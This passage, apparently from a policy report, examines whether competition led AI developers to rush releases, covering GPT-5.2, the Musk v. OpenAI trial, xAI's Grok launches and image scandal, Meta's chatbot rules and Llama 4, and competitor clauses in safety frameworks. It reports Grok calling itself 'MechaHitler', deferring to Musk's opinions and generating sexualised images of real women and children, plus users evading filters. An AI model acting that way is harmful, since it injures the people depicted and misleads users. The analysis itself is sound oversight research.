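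Simo could be right about the memo even if competition moved the release date. When Altman wrote the memo, he was already promising the model for the following week. If OpenAI did bring the launch forward, it had probably decided to do so by then. Gemini 3 could have prompted both that decision and the memo. Simo also said that OpenAI had been building GPT-5.2 for many months. As Kahn points out, business customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so it must have existed before the code red. This is strong evidence that OpenAI did not build the model in response to Google's, but it doesn't show when the company had planned to release it.

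An earlier release date could have meant skipping some of GPT-5.2's safety tests, or only some final improvements. Customers with early access, including Notion, Shopify and Zoom, spent several weeks checking how well the model worked, so that period doesn't count as safety testing. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled some employees who wanted to postpone the launch to improve the model.

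OpenAI published GPT-5.2's system card on launch day as an update to the GPT-5 card. It covers tests for forbidden content, tricks that get round the model's safeguards, and dangerous capabilities. As with GPT-5, OpenAI applied its strictest biological safeguards, and it judged that GPT-5.2 did not reach the "High" threshold for cyberattacks or for improving AI systems. OpenAI said its approach to safeguards was largely the same as for the two previous models, which would have saved time. The card does not give start and end dates for testing or list any tests that staff dropped. A rival's launch may have brought GPT-5.2's release forward, but no public evidence shows that the model was tested less as a result.

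The code red also delayed other products. Altman postponed OpenAI's advertising plans, and The Wall Street Journal reported that he had also put off work on AI agents for shopping and health. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called the code red "a way of forcing company focus" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*). A company has a limited number of engineers and chips, so rushing one product can delay several others. Whether Gemini 3 seems to have sped OpenAI up or slowed it down therefore depends on whether a researcher looks at GPT-5.2 or at advertising.

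However, OpenAI postponed the agents to free people for ChatGPT, not for safety, and it has not said that anyone used the extra weeks to test them. An agent that can buy things on a user's behalf may well have needed more testing than a better chatbot did.

Google had declared its own code red after ChatGPT came out. Sundar Pichai said in 2025 that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", and that the product still had a lot of issues when OpenAI launched first. Chief executives rarely explain release decisions on the record, but this explanation is hard to interpret. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, almost four months after ChatGPT's launch. If Google would have launched a few months later anyway, ChatGPT may have changed the date only slightly, and may have had more effect on how many faults Google was willing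 to accept.

### Evidence under oath

Witnesses in court risk prosecution if they lie, so their testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation. The main source of such testimony is the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, held in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its non-profit mission. Release decisions came up only in passing, because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (quoted in Associated Press, *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk*, 2026).

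The most relevant testimony came from Murati, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs a competing company. In a recorded deposition that the court heard on 6 May, she said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Keach Hagey had described a matching incident in The Wall Street Journal in 2025, and Murati's testimony supports part of it on the record and under oath. In Hagey's account, the model was GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's top lawyer told Murati that he had not said what Altman attributed to him.

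Murati had a commercial reason to damage a competitor, but she doesn't seem to have been simply hostile to Altman, since she had still wanted him as chief executive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Altman rejected the general attack on his honesty, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

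Even if Murati's answer is entirely accurate, it covers only what Altman told her. It does not establish that the model was released without a review, or that a competitor was the reason for wanting to skip one. It does show a weakness in internal oversight, because a chief executive who can declare a model exempt does not need to overrule the safety board. In this case, the check was a senior manager who doubted what she had heard.

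Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Schizer, an expert on non-profit organisations, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct. As the Piedmont Exedra explains, his role was to give an opinion on facts that Molo still had to prove, so his answer adds nothing to the evidence that Altman did these things.

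Khaleej Times reports that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, also testified that the company launched ChatGPT without telling the board. This supports Helen Toner's earlier account, but Zilis has children with Musk, so she is not a neutral witness.

The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI neither supports nor undermines Murati's account. After less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about time limits and did not rule on the allegations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

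Musk admitted in his testimony that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues these safety reports, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. He may not have recognised the phrase, since companies usually call them system cards or model cards. If he didn't know of the documents at all, the person with the most power over Grok's releases was not reading the main public report on their safety.

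Outside the trial, staff accounts from 2026 are scarce. A former xAI engineer claimed in a lawsuit that the company illegally fired him after he raised safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026).

### Who speaks and who stays silent

Eight people spoke to the Financial Times, but outsiders don't know how many worked on the tests. Eight critics would be a large share of 20 testers but a small share of 200, and the others may have been satisfied or afraid to speak. Satisfied testers have little reason to call a reporter, so press accounts are probably more negative than the typical tester's view.

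Confidentiality agreements can keep staff from voicing concerns, so silence from people who have signed one is not evidence that they are content. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to exempt staff from these agreements so they could warn regulators and the public.

A statement is more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests. Todor Markov was one of 12 former OpenAI employees who asked to submit arguments in Musk's case. He told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. His willingness to risk that loss suggests that he was sincere, though not that he was right. The case was also about OpenAI's structure, not its testing windows. By the same reasoning, the most convincing statement about GPT-4o came from OpenAI's own representative, who called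 the schedule squeezed despite having every reason to call it comfortable.

These accounts may also be out of date. OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026 while it strengthened its security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It now says it should meet its safety requirements even if this makes its models' capabilities grow more slowly.

### A survey of 272 experts

Most of these insiders worked at one company. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked a much wider group about competition. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing the group's anonymous ratings and reasons. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

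The experts rated 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics". The study defined this as companies or states racing to develop and deploy AI, which increases the risk that they release unsafe and error-prone systems. Except for a question about their overall concerns, experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If an expert gave 4 points to negligible harm, 10 to minor, 35 to substantial, 35 to severe and 16 to catastrophic, the average severity would be 0.04 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.16 × 5, or 3.49.

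That was also the panel's average for competitive dynamics, which tied for the highest of all 24 risks with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks:

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
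| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 16.6% figure runs from 12.0% to 21.6%, so the order of these risks is uncertain. Competition also ranked lower, outside the top five, when each expert named the three risks that worried them most.

The last column, the most interesting for oversight, shows that the panel thought practical measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition by more than half, a larger proportional fall than for the other three risks. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall, but that explanation works less well here because competition started lower than the other three. The result suggests that experts think the risk can be reduced, but the study did not specify the measures, so one expert may have imagined mandatory testing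 and another an international treaty.

The percentages deserve caution. The panelists were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some panelists volunteered, and volunteers may worry more than their colleagues. Only 20% of the 826 invitees the researchers could track completed the survey. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

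The survey also can't confirm that competition shortens tests, because the definition already assumes that racing makes unsafe releases more likely. The experts judged how much harm would follow. Their opinion isn't wholly independent of the other research on racing either. Many of the study's contributing authors sat on the panel, and one contributing author, The Anh Han, co-wrote the race experiment with paid participants.

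The same method would suit a narrower survey, which could anonymously ask everyone who has tested a frontier model how many days they had, which version they received, and whether the developer cut their testing time after a rival's announcement. It would also reach testers who had no complaints and testers whom reporters had not found.

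## How xAI and Meta responded to rivals

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each control most of the votes in their companies, so staff and directors can urge them to hold a product back but can't force them to. If independent oversight protects safety testing from competition, competition should weaken testing most at companies like these. Both companies have released products with weak safeguards. But a rival's launch can explain such a release only if the launch came first or the company expected it, and the founder's own preferences sometimes explain the decision better.

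### Grok 4's missing report

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after an earlier version had praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The company published no system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that xAI had promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless".

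xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) links to a Grok 4 model card dated 20 August, six weeks after that model's launch.

Users soon found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk had said about a political question before answering it. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the earlier scandal, and answered "MechaHitler". xAI changed the model's instructions to stop both behaviors. A few days of trials with political questions would probably have exposed the first. The second depended on a meme that was only days old, so testers could have caught it only if xAI had postponed the launch after the scandal.

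No rival's launch explains Grok 4's release date well. Musk had promised a model called Grok 3.5 for early May and then skipped it, so Grok 4 was late by his own plan. OpenAI was expected to launch GPT-5 that summer, and xAI may have wanted to release first. But if Hendrycks was right that the tests were complete, publishing the results would have taken little time. A small safety staff, or a chief executive who didn't ask for a report, would explain the missing report at least as well as a race would.

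### Companions and "spicy" videos

Within a week of launching Grok 4, xAI added animated companions to the Grok app, including Ani, an anime character who flirts with users. In August it released Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. A reporter at The Verge used the setting to generate a video of a celebrity and got a topless one without asking for nudity.

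xAI wasn't copying its main rivals here, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered nothing similar. Smaller companies such as Character.AI had already shown that people would spend hours talking to artificial companions. If anything, xAI's larger competitors followed its lead. Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, though OpenAI then postponed the change.

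Competition may still have mattered, because a company whose models trail its rivals' can attract users by offering what those rivals refuse to. This pressure affects which safeguards the company builds but may not change its launch date, so a study of release dates could miss it.

### The image scandal

In late December 2025, X made it much easier to edit other people's photographs with Grok. Two rivals had already released new image editors, Google in November and OpenAI on 16 December. Users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

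Rivals' launches might explain why X wanted an image editor that month, but they don't explain why its filters were so weak. Some users had also bypassed the filters on Google's and OpenAI's tools, but those tools didn't publish the result under the victim's post, as X's did. A reviewer who examined how the feature worked on X, as well as what the model could draw, would have had a good chance of foreseeing the problem.

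xAI's existing safety report was little help. The Grok 4.1 card, published about five weeks earlier, described filters that block requests for child sexual abuse material, along with tests of whether the chat model refused harmful requests. A good refusal score for a chat model reveals little about an image editor that anyone on a social network can point at a stranger's photograph.

X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, roughly two weeks after the requests began to spread. About a week later it announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes. By then governments had started to act:

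| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 January 2026 | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked access to Grok for a time |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British media regulator | Opened an investigation into X |
| 16 January | California's attorney general | Ordered xAI to stop |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation under the EU's law on online platforms |
| 24 March | City of Baltimore | Sued xAI |
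| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon | Sued SpaceX's AI company |
| 1 December | New Mexico | Sued Musk himself, with xAI, X and SpaceX |

The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* lists state laws that the attorney general believed xAI was breaking, including criminal laws on sexual images of minors. In a joint letter, attorneys general across the country asked xAI how it would stop Grok from making such images, remove the existing ones and act against the users responsible. According to the D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*, they also wanted every X user to be able to decide whether Grok could edit their content. This is an ordinary product setting that X could have included from the start.

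The lawsuits go further, but their claims remain allegations. Baltimore accuses xAI of breaking consumer protection law (Stempel, 2026, *Baltimore sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok sexual 'deepfakes'*). Virginia and Oregon argue that the company misled customers by calling Grok safe. Virginia counts more than 20,000 Grok images sexualising children that users uploaded to X in December and January (the Hungarian news site 444, 2026, *Két amerikai tagállam beperelte Musk cégét*). This count is close to the campaign group's estimate and may derive from it, so it doesn't necessarily confirm that estimate. Virginia also claims that users could easily avoid the words that triggered Grok's filters. SpaceX responded that it had strengthened the filters and was helping the police find people who made such images.

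xAI has also gone after a user. Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, reports that the company sued a man in July 2026 for allegedly using Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones, in breach of its terms of service. Such suits may deter some people, but they do nothing to show that a feature was ready when it launched.

New Mexico's complaint is the most interesting for oversight because it names Musk personally. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports the state's claim that the companies ignored years of warnings, including some from their own staff. SpaceX's limits on shareholder lawsuits don't apply to states, so governments can put pressure on a founder whom nobody inside the company can overrule. But so far, governments have acted on Grok only after the harm was public.

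### The people who might have objected

The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI had only two or three people working on safety, and that Musk had pressed staff to increase the time users spent with Grok. CNN had reported a month earlier that three members of the safety team had recently left, and that Musk had complained in a meeting about restrictions on the image generator.

Several former employees spoke anonymously to The Verge. One said that "there is zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk deliberately made the model less restricted because he saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. "Zero" is an exaggeration, since xAI did filter some requests and publish test results, but the Post's staff count supports the general complaint.

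Former staff also described xAI as "stuck in the catch-up phase". Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes one who told The Verge that the company was "iterating really fast" but never moved clearly ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic. This fits the idea that companies cut precautions when they fall behind, though experiments on that idea gave mixed results. The desire to catch up might explain hurried launches, but allowing sexual content doesn't make a model finish training sooner or score better on a coding test. Musk's dislike of restrictions and his wish for more engagement explain the "spicy" features better.

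Musk says some staff had to go so that xAI could work faster. In reply to the criticism, he wrote on X that safety is everyone's job and that xAI didn't need a powerless department to reassure outsiders. A safety team that cannot delay a launch may indeed only make a company look careful, and engineers who feel responsible for their own work may catch more faults than a separate team would. But engineers with a launch to finish have little time to look for unusual dangers, and if nobody in particular is responsible for deciding to wait, the decision falls to Musk.

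Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former engineer, sued xAI in a California court. Kim claims that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was failing to make safety a priority, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety. If he proves this, the case would show that xAI fired an employee for raising safety concerns, roughly three months before the image scandal. It wouldn't show that a rival's launch made xAI unwilling to listen.

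### What SpaceX's investors were told

Investors could in theory have forced xAI to improve by refusing to buy shares in SpaceX. Shortly before the company published its prospectus in 2026, two former OpenAI employees and several AI safety groups sent investors a letter about what they called "unpriced risks" at xAI. They cited the sexualised images and Grok bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. WIRED quoted co-author Page Hedley as saying that xAI had the worst safety practices "nearly across the board" among frontier developers. The signatories are campaigners, and Hedley was launching a new watchdog, so they had reasons to write a striking letter. But they also credited xAI with expanding an agreement that lets the US government test its models before release.

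They wanted SpaceX to say whether xAI would keep building frontier models at all, since it had just agreed to rent much of its computing power to Anthropic. If so, they wanted a public plan for safety and governance.

SpaceX's prospectus warned that combining acquired businesses is "inherently complex, costly and time-consuming", and that the company was still changing the staff and structure of its AI business. SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, told the Securities and Exchange Commission that this was not enough. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), the group complained that the filing left out the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March, and Musk's public remark in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The group owns no SpaceX shares, and its main concern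 was whether xAI was still worth what SpaceX had paid.

SpaceX still raised $75 billion. Buyers may have judged the risk small compared with the rocket and satellite businesses. Because of Musk's voting power, investors who worried about Grok could do little except decline to buy.

### Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7

After the listing, xAI, now SpaceXAI, released three flagship models within 11 weeks of one another. Their safety documents are much fuller than Grok 4's.

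| Model | Launch | Safety report | How the company compared it with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July; revised 20 July | "Opus-class", but faster and cheaper |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Model card with tests of refusals, child safety and jailbreaks | Level with GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Claude Fable 5 on an index of benchmarks |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Model card with tests of safeguards | Cheaper per coding task than GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 |

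Grok 4.5 came out the day before the public launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the US government's security concerns had delayed since June, as CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* reported. Grok 4.1 had also appeared one day before a rival's model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. SpaceXAI may have chosen these dates to get attention before its rivals did. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and Musk attributed the timing of Grok 4.5 to good feedback from people who tried the test version, according to NDTV. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) also tied the wider release to that feedback. Moving a finished model's release by a day or two would hardly have affected its testing.

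Musk described Grok 4.5 as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.7, which was no longer Anthropic's strongest model. According to SpaceXAI's own figures, Grok 4.5 solved 64.7% of SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks, compared with 64.3% for Opus 4.7 and about 80% for Claude Fable 5. Grok 4.5 competed on price, at $6 per million output tokens (pieces of text the model writes) against $25 for the Opus models. Musk also called it "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

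The safety report was six days late this time, compared with six weeks for Grok 4. Unless SpaceXAI published another document on launch day, even a six-day delay is hard to reconcile with California's reporting law. The tests seem more useful than before because, unless the card states otherwise, SpaceXAI ran them on the final version of the model. When users tried to trick the model, it complied with 0.73% of requests it should have refused. It complied with none of the requests in the child-safety tests.

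Those child-safety results don't show that SpaceXAI had fixed the problem behind the scandal. Grok 4.5 accepts images but mainly produces text, and the company at first kept it out of X and the consumer Grok apps. The card also doesn't name any outside group that tested the model's safeguards.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published three months earlier, covered tests for malicious use and loss of control, which xAI ran under its own safety policy. The Grok 4.5 card opens with coding scores, and in it SpaceXAI presents fewer restrictions as a selling point, promising "non-intrusive" safeguards. SpaceXAI adds that it never switches a user's request to a weaker model without telling them, which looks like a reference to Anthropic, whose Fable 5 appears in the revised tables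 "with fallback".

The first version also counted a rival's refusals as failures. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model can reproduce known software flaws, SpaceXAI gave Grok 4.5 a score of 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 a score of zero, with a note that Anthropic's models had refused the tasks. Six days later, SpaceXAI replaced the zero with 78.1%, Anthropic's own figure for a version without safeguards. The revision cut Grok's lead over Claude from 80 percentage points to about two and showed two other rivals above Grok.

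The revision seems to have introduced a new mistake. On DeepSearchQA, a test of research skills, Grok 4.5's score changed from 85.3% to 38.4% and Opus 4.8's from 84.8% to 40.7%. The new figures are identical to the two models' scores elsewhere in the card on RelBench, a test of predictions from databases, so someone probably copied the wrong figures. Errors like these suggest that the staff who wrote the card were in a hurry, but they don't show that the safety tests were careless.

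Grok 4.6 came out 35 days after Grok 4.5. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) attributes much of the improvement to longer training. To get the EU code's 20 business days, outside testers would have needed a near-final Grok 4.6 by 15 July, a week after Grok 4.5 came out. SpaceXAI could have met that date only by overlapping the two models' schedules. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* covers much the same safety tests as the previous card.

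Grok 4.7 came out another 40 days later. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the model had new safeguards and that SpaceX claimed record scores for blocking harmful biology and hacking requests. The hacking test, HackerBench, is SpaceXAI's own. The coding test on which Grok 4.7 was cheaper than its rivals belongs to Cursor, a company that SpaceX was buying or already owned. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* refers readers to an official card for the safeguard results. The upgrades may well be real, but outsiders would need to repeat the tests to know how Grok compares with other models.

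The cause of the improvement since 2025 is unclear. California's reporting law, the investigations, the stock listing and the wish to sell to businesses all came at about the same time, and any of them could have led SpaceXAI to publish more. None of them gave anyone inside the company the power to overrule Musk.

### When Musk waited

Musk doesn't always release a model as soon as he can. In November 2025 he said that Grok 5 would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still had no release date. By then Grok 4 was nearly a year old and scored below models from more than ten competitors, according to the Swedish site Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*. Falling behind apparently wasn't enough to force a launch that spring. But Musk might have waited because the model wasn't good enough to impress anyone, in which case the delay isn't evidence of caution.

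Cost can also restrain Musk. Grok Bot, an agent that carries out tasks unattended, grew from under 100,000 daily users in early September 2026 to more than 600,000 by late October. SpaceX then cut how much subscribers could use it. Musk explained on 1 November that the cost of serving the product was "unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026). He was willing to annoy customers of his fastest-growing product when it lost money, whereas X first responded to the image scandal by keeping the feature and charging for it.

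### Meta's chatbot rules

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg had pressed staff to loosen the limits on Meta's chatbots to make them more engaging. According to unnamed employees, he said that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and wouldn't miss out on this. The newspaper's reporters found that the chatbots would take part in sexual role-play, even with accounts registered to minors. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards and called the tests contrived, but it then blocked such role-play for those accounts.

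If the quotation is accurate, Zuckerberg was thinking about Snapchat and TikTok, which had taken young users from Meta years earlier, and not about an AI model that a competitor had just launched. Fear of repeating that loss could lead Meta to weaken safeguards even when no rival had launched anything.

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages, which allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rulebook, as had its chief ethicist, and the company removed those passages only after Reuters asked about them.

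One reason may be that reviewers knew what Zuckerberg wanted. Internal messages became public in January 2026 through a separate lawsuit by New Mexico against Meta. Reuters reported that an employee's summary of a meeting in early 2024 described Zuckerberg as wanting to talk about choice and "non-censorship". In another message, an employee wrote that staff had pushed to let parents turn the chatbots off, but managers had refused because of a decision by "Mark". Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively.

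These messages suggest a view of censorship much like the one former xAI staff attribute to Musk. A desire to keep users engaged would explain the decision equally well, since Meta earns its money from the time people spend on its apps. That motive is partly competitive, because people who leave Meta's apps go to someone else's, but it can explain the decision without any particular launch by a rival. Days before the trial in New Mexico, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built parental controls. As with Grok, the restriction came when a court or regulator was already involved.

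### Vibes and Llama 4

Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, on 25 September 2025. Five days later, OpenAI launched its Sora app, which also let people make and scroll through AI videos. Meta couldn't have been responding to Sora's launch, though it may have heard that the app was coming. Vibes first ran on models from two other companies, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs, while Meta worked on its own. That suggests Meta cared more about releasing a product early than about having its own technology ready. But no evidence has emerged that Meta shortened any safety tests to release Vibes early, and its belief in short videos was reason enough to build Vibes without competition from OpenAI.

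Llama 4 is a better example of a rushed release, though the main dispute was about benchmark scores, not safety. Meta released the first two Llama 4 models on Saturday, 5 April 2025. When asked why the company chose a weekend, Zuckerberg said that was when the model was ready. DeepSeek's R1 had embarrassed Meta in January by matching far more expensive models, and The Information reported that Meta had since postponed Llama 4 at least twice because it did poorly on reasoning and mathematics. R1 may therefore have delayed Llama 4, by raising the standard it had to meet, before it put pressure on Meta to hurry.

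Meta advertised a score that put its Maverick model second on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. He said performance was uneven because Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, before other services had time to adjust their software.

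Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. He was leaving after disagreements about the company's direction, so he wasn't neutral, but the LMArena result supports his account. He also said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved, which would mean the controlling founder was misled along with the public. Even a chief executive whom nobody can remove depends on staff to tell him that a model is disappointing, and they may be slow to do so if they know he wants to catch up.

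The hurry mattered more because Meta let people download Llama 4, so it could neither recall their copies nor fix the safeguards in them.

### A year's wait, then a safety delay

After Llama 4, Zuckerberg replaced the leaders of Meta's AI work, hired researchers from rivals at great expense and put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge. Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Unlike the Llama models, Muse Spark was not available for download.

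OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released several major models that year. Zuckerberg could wait because advertising paid for the research and shareholders could not dismiss him, which is roughly what defenders of founder control would predict. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that Meta had delayed the new model because it trailed competitors in internal tests. Rivals' progress again seems to have delayed a release, and concern about quality explains the wait better than concern about safety does.

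A founder with a controlling vote, such as Zuckerberg, can stop a launch as well as force one. ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, reported in September 2026 that Zuckerberg said Meta had held back a Muse model because of concerns about safety and security.

It is harder to say how much the delay proves about Meta's caution. Zuckerberg mentioned it while other executives were calling for an industry-wide slowdown, which he implied was unnecessary, and an example of Meta restraining itself helped his argument. Still, Meta gave up some time in the market, which a chief executive who cared only about speed would not have done.

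Staff with worrying test results could only have tried to persuade Zuckerberg, so the decision also depended on him agreeing with them.

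## Safety policies that refer to rivals, and the restraint of 2026

Zuckerberg can end a delay whenever he likes. A written safety policy should bind a company more firmly, because the company states in advance which test results require which safeguards. But some developers' policies include a competitor clause, a provision under which a rival's conduct could change those requirements.

### OpenAI's clause

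In April 2025, OpenAI added a competitor clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it:

- rigorously confirms that the risks have actually changed,
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment,
- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
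- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause almost immediately. OpenAI's promise to publicly acknowledge any use of the clause is probably the most useful condition, because using it quietly would break the company's own policy. No such acknowledgement is publicly known.

The other conditions require judgement by people who work for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders approve or reject their internal safety advisers' recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. It would also be hard to decide whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable", since companies seldom publish enough detail about them.

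A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a model with "Critical" capabilities. Astra reached that level for cyberattacks in September 2026, when OpenAI was already rewriting the policy. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August that much of the existing text dated from 2023.

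Later that September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing certain frontier training runs. These would be modeled on safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power companies use. OpenAI said it was working on a framework for these documents, but it doesn't appear to have published the full rewrite by early December, so outsiders can't tell whether the competitor clause will survive. The old framework still matters because OpenAI (2026) described it in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

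### Anthropic's narrower promise to delay

Anthropic had a competitor clause before OpenAI did. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and to press the US government to regulate them.

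The main text of the policy still committed Anthropic to pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with a promise to delay only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. It relies more on a published list of safety goals and regular risk reports.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest security standards alone.

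A company with a lead can wait for a while without being overtaken, so the new promise applies when waiting helps rivals least. But the median lead on Epoch AI's index was only about seven weeks, and a promise that ends with the lead would usually expire within that time. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is ahead and whether its lead is significant.

### The policies of Google, Meta and xAI

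Google revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. It presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause because it can apply when rivals fail to adopt similar protections, even if none of them has released a dangerous system.

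Meta's framework from the same month refers to rivals less directly. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the risk. A model is no longer unique in this sense once a competitor's model can do the same thing, so a competitor's launch could move a Meta model out of the most restricted category.

In August 2025 xAI set numerical limits. For example, it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the forbidden questions in its tests. A limit like this does not depend on what rivals release, although Musk can change it.

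Clauses about competitors are fairly common in AI developers' safety policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that several companies measure their own risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

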